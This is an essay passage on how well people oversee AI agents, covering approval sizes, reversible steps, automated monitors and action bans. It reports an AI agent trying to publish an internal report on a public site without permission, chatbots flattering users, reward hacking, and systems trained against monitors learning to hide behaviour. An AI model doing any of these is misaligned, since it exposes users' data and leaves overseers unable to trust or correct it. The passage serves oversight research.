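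AlphaGo can only play on the empty points of the board, while a computer agent can do things nobody thought to forbid. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A user might never have anticipated this, but would probably have recognised it as wrong at once. Some bad actions outside games are therefore harder to foresee than a subtle mistake in Go, but easier to recognise. Others work through parts of the world that the overseer doesn't understand, which is why Yudkowsky expects oversight to be harder outside games.

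Overseers often have more time than commentators. They can look things up, run a test or wait a day before deciding. The extra time helps most when the information they lack already exists. It would help less with a decision like move 37, if Wu is right that nobody can calculate its long-term value. Overseers can also have too much work to review in the time available. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* raises the possibility of models writing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

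AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves, whereas a language model can explain what it plans to do and answer questions. An explanation is useful when it gives the overseer something to check, such as a file to open or a calculation to repeat. Otherwise it may only make the action sound more reasonable. In debate experiments, criticism from a second adviser helped weak judges only under some conditions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting a system justify its actions before approval can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

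The most important difference may be that developers often train AI systems on human approval, whereas AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of chatbots that learn to tell users what they want to hear. Overseers of such a system will probably miss more of its mistakes, and the fact that an action looks right will be weaker evidence that it is right.

Training a system against a monitor can make this worse, because the system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

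### What each remedy changes

Giving people more time can help them catch a larger share of mistakes, but only if they use it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or dislike the style, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught. Still, people pay more attention to plans, and a few careful decisions are probably more useful than hundreds of reflexive ones.

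Deciding how much a person should approve at once involves a trade-off. Small steps are easier to understand, but approving many of them wears people out, and steps that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful plan. A long plan shows how the steps fit together but is harder to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. This makes sense for approvals too, though an overseer who overestimates their own accuracy will choose steps that are too large.

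Making steps reversible limits the harm when a reviewer misses a mistake, though it doesn't improve the reviewer's judgment. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of a project and submit its changes for review before they affect anyone else. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews the finished changes in the morning. This lets people judge a result instead of predicting it, much as a Go player can use an engine to evaluate a move after the game. But a company can't take back data that an agent has already sent to strangers. Even when a change can be undone, somebody has to notice the problem before other work depends on it.

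An independent check can increase the share of mistakes caught if it finds ones that the first overseer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the automated check rejected would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

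The automated check is also fallible. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples. After Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the check, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A check might do much worse on mistakes that neither its designers nor its attackers thought of. If the agent and its reviewer come from the same developer and learned from similar data, they may overlook the same things. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also pass some approvals to a separate reviewing agent. This saves the user work, but someone still has to find out how often the reviewer is wrong.

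Another option is to choose more carefully who decides each case. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made errors when combining the AI's opinion with their own, so it was better to leave most cases to either the AI or a radiologist working alone. Employers and courts could also measure whose overrides help, but only in fields with a reliable record of outcomes. Seniority would have been a poor way to find the bail judges who beat the algorithm, because they had about as much experience as the others.

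Banning a whole class of actions avoids the need to judge each one. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders, however good the agent's reason seems. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The ban will block some useful actions. But nobody has to work out what is wrong with a clever plan, so the ban should keep working as the system becomes more capable, provided the system can't get around it.

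Such limits depend on how well people define the class of actions. As of June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had a rule that let Claude Code run programs in a language such as Python without asking. That rule is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files, send data or do almost anything else the user can do. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores these rules.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service. Users might review these changes better if routine requests didn't take up their attention, but the experiment with 1,053 testers didn't test this because each tester saw the dangerous command among routine requests. A better test would show people only a few important decisions, include subtle mistakes as well as obvious ones, and count how many good actions people reject.
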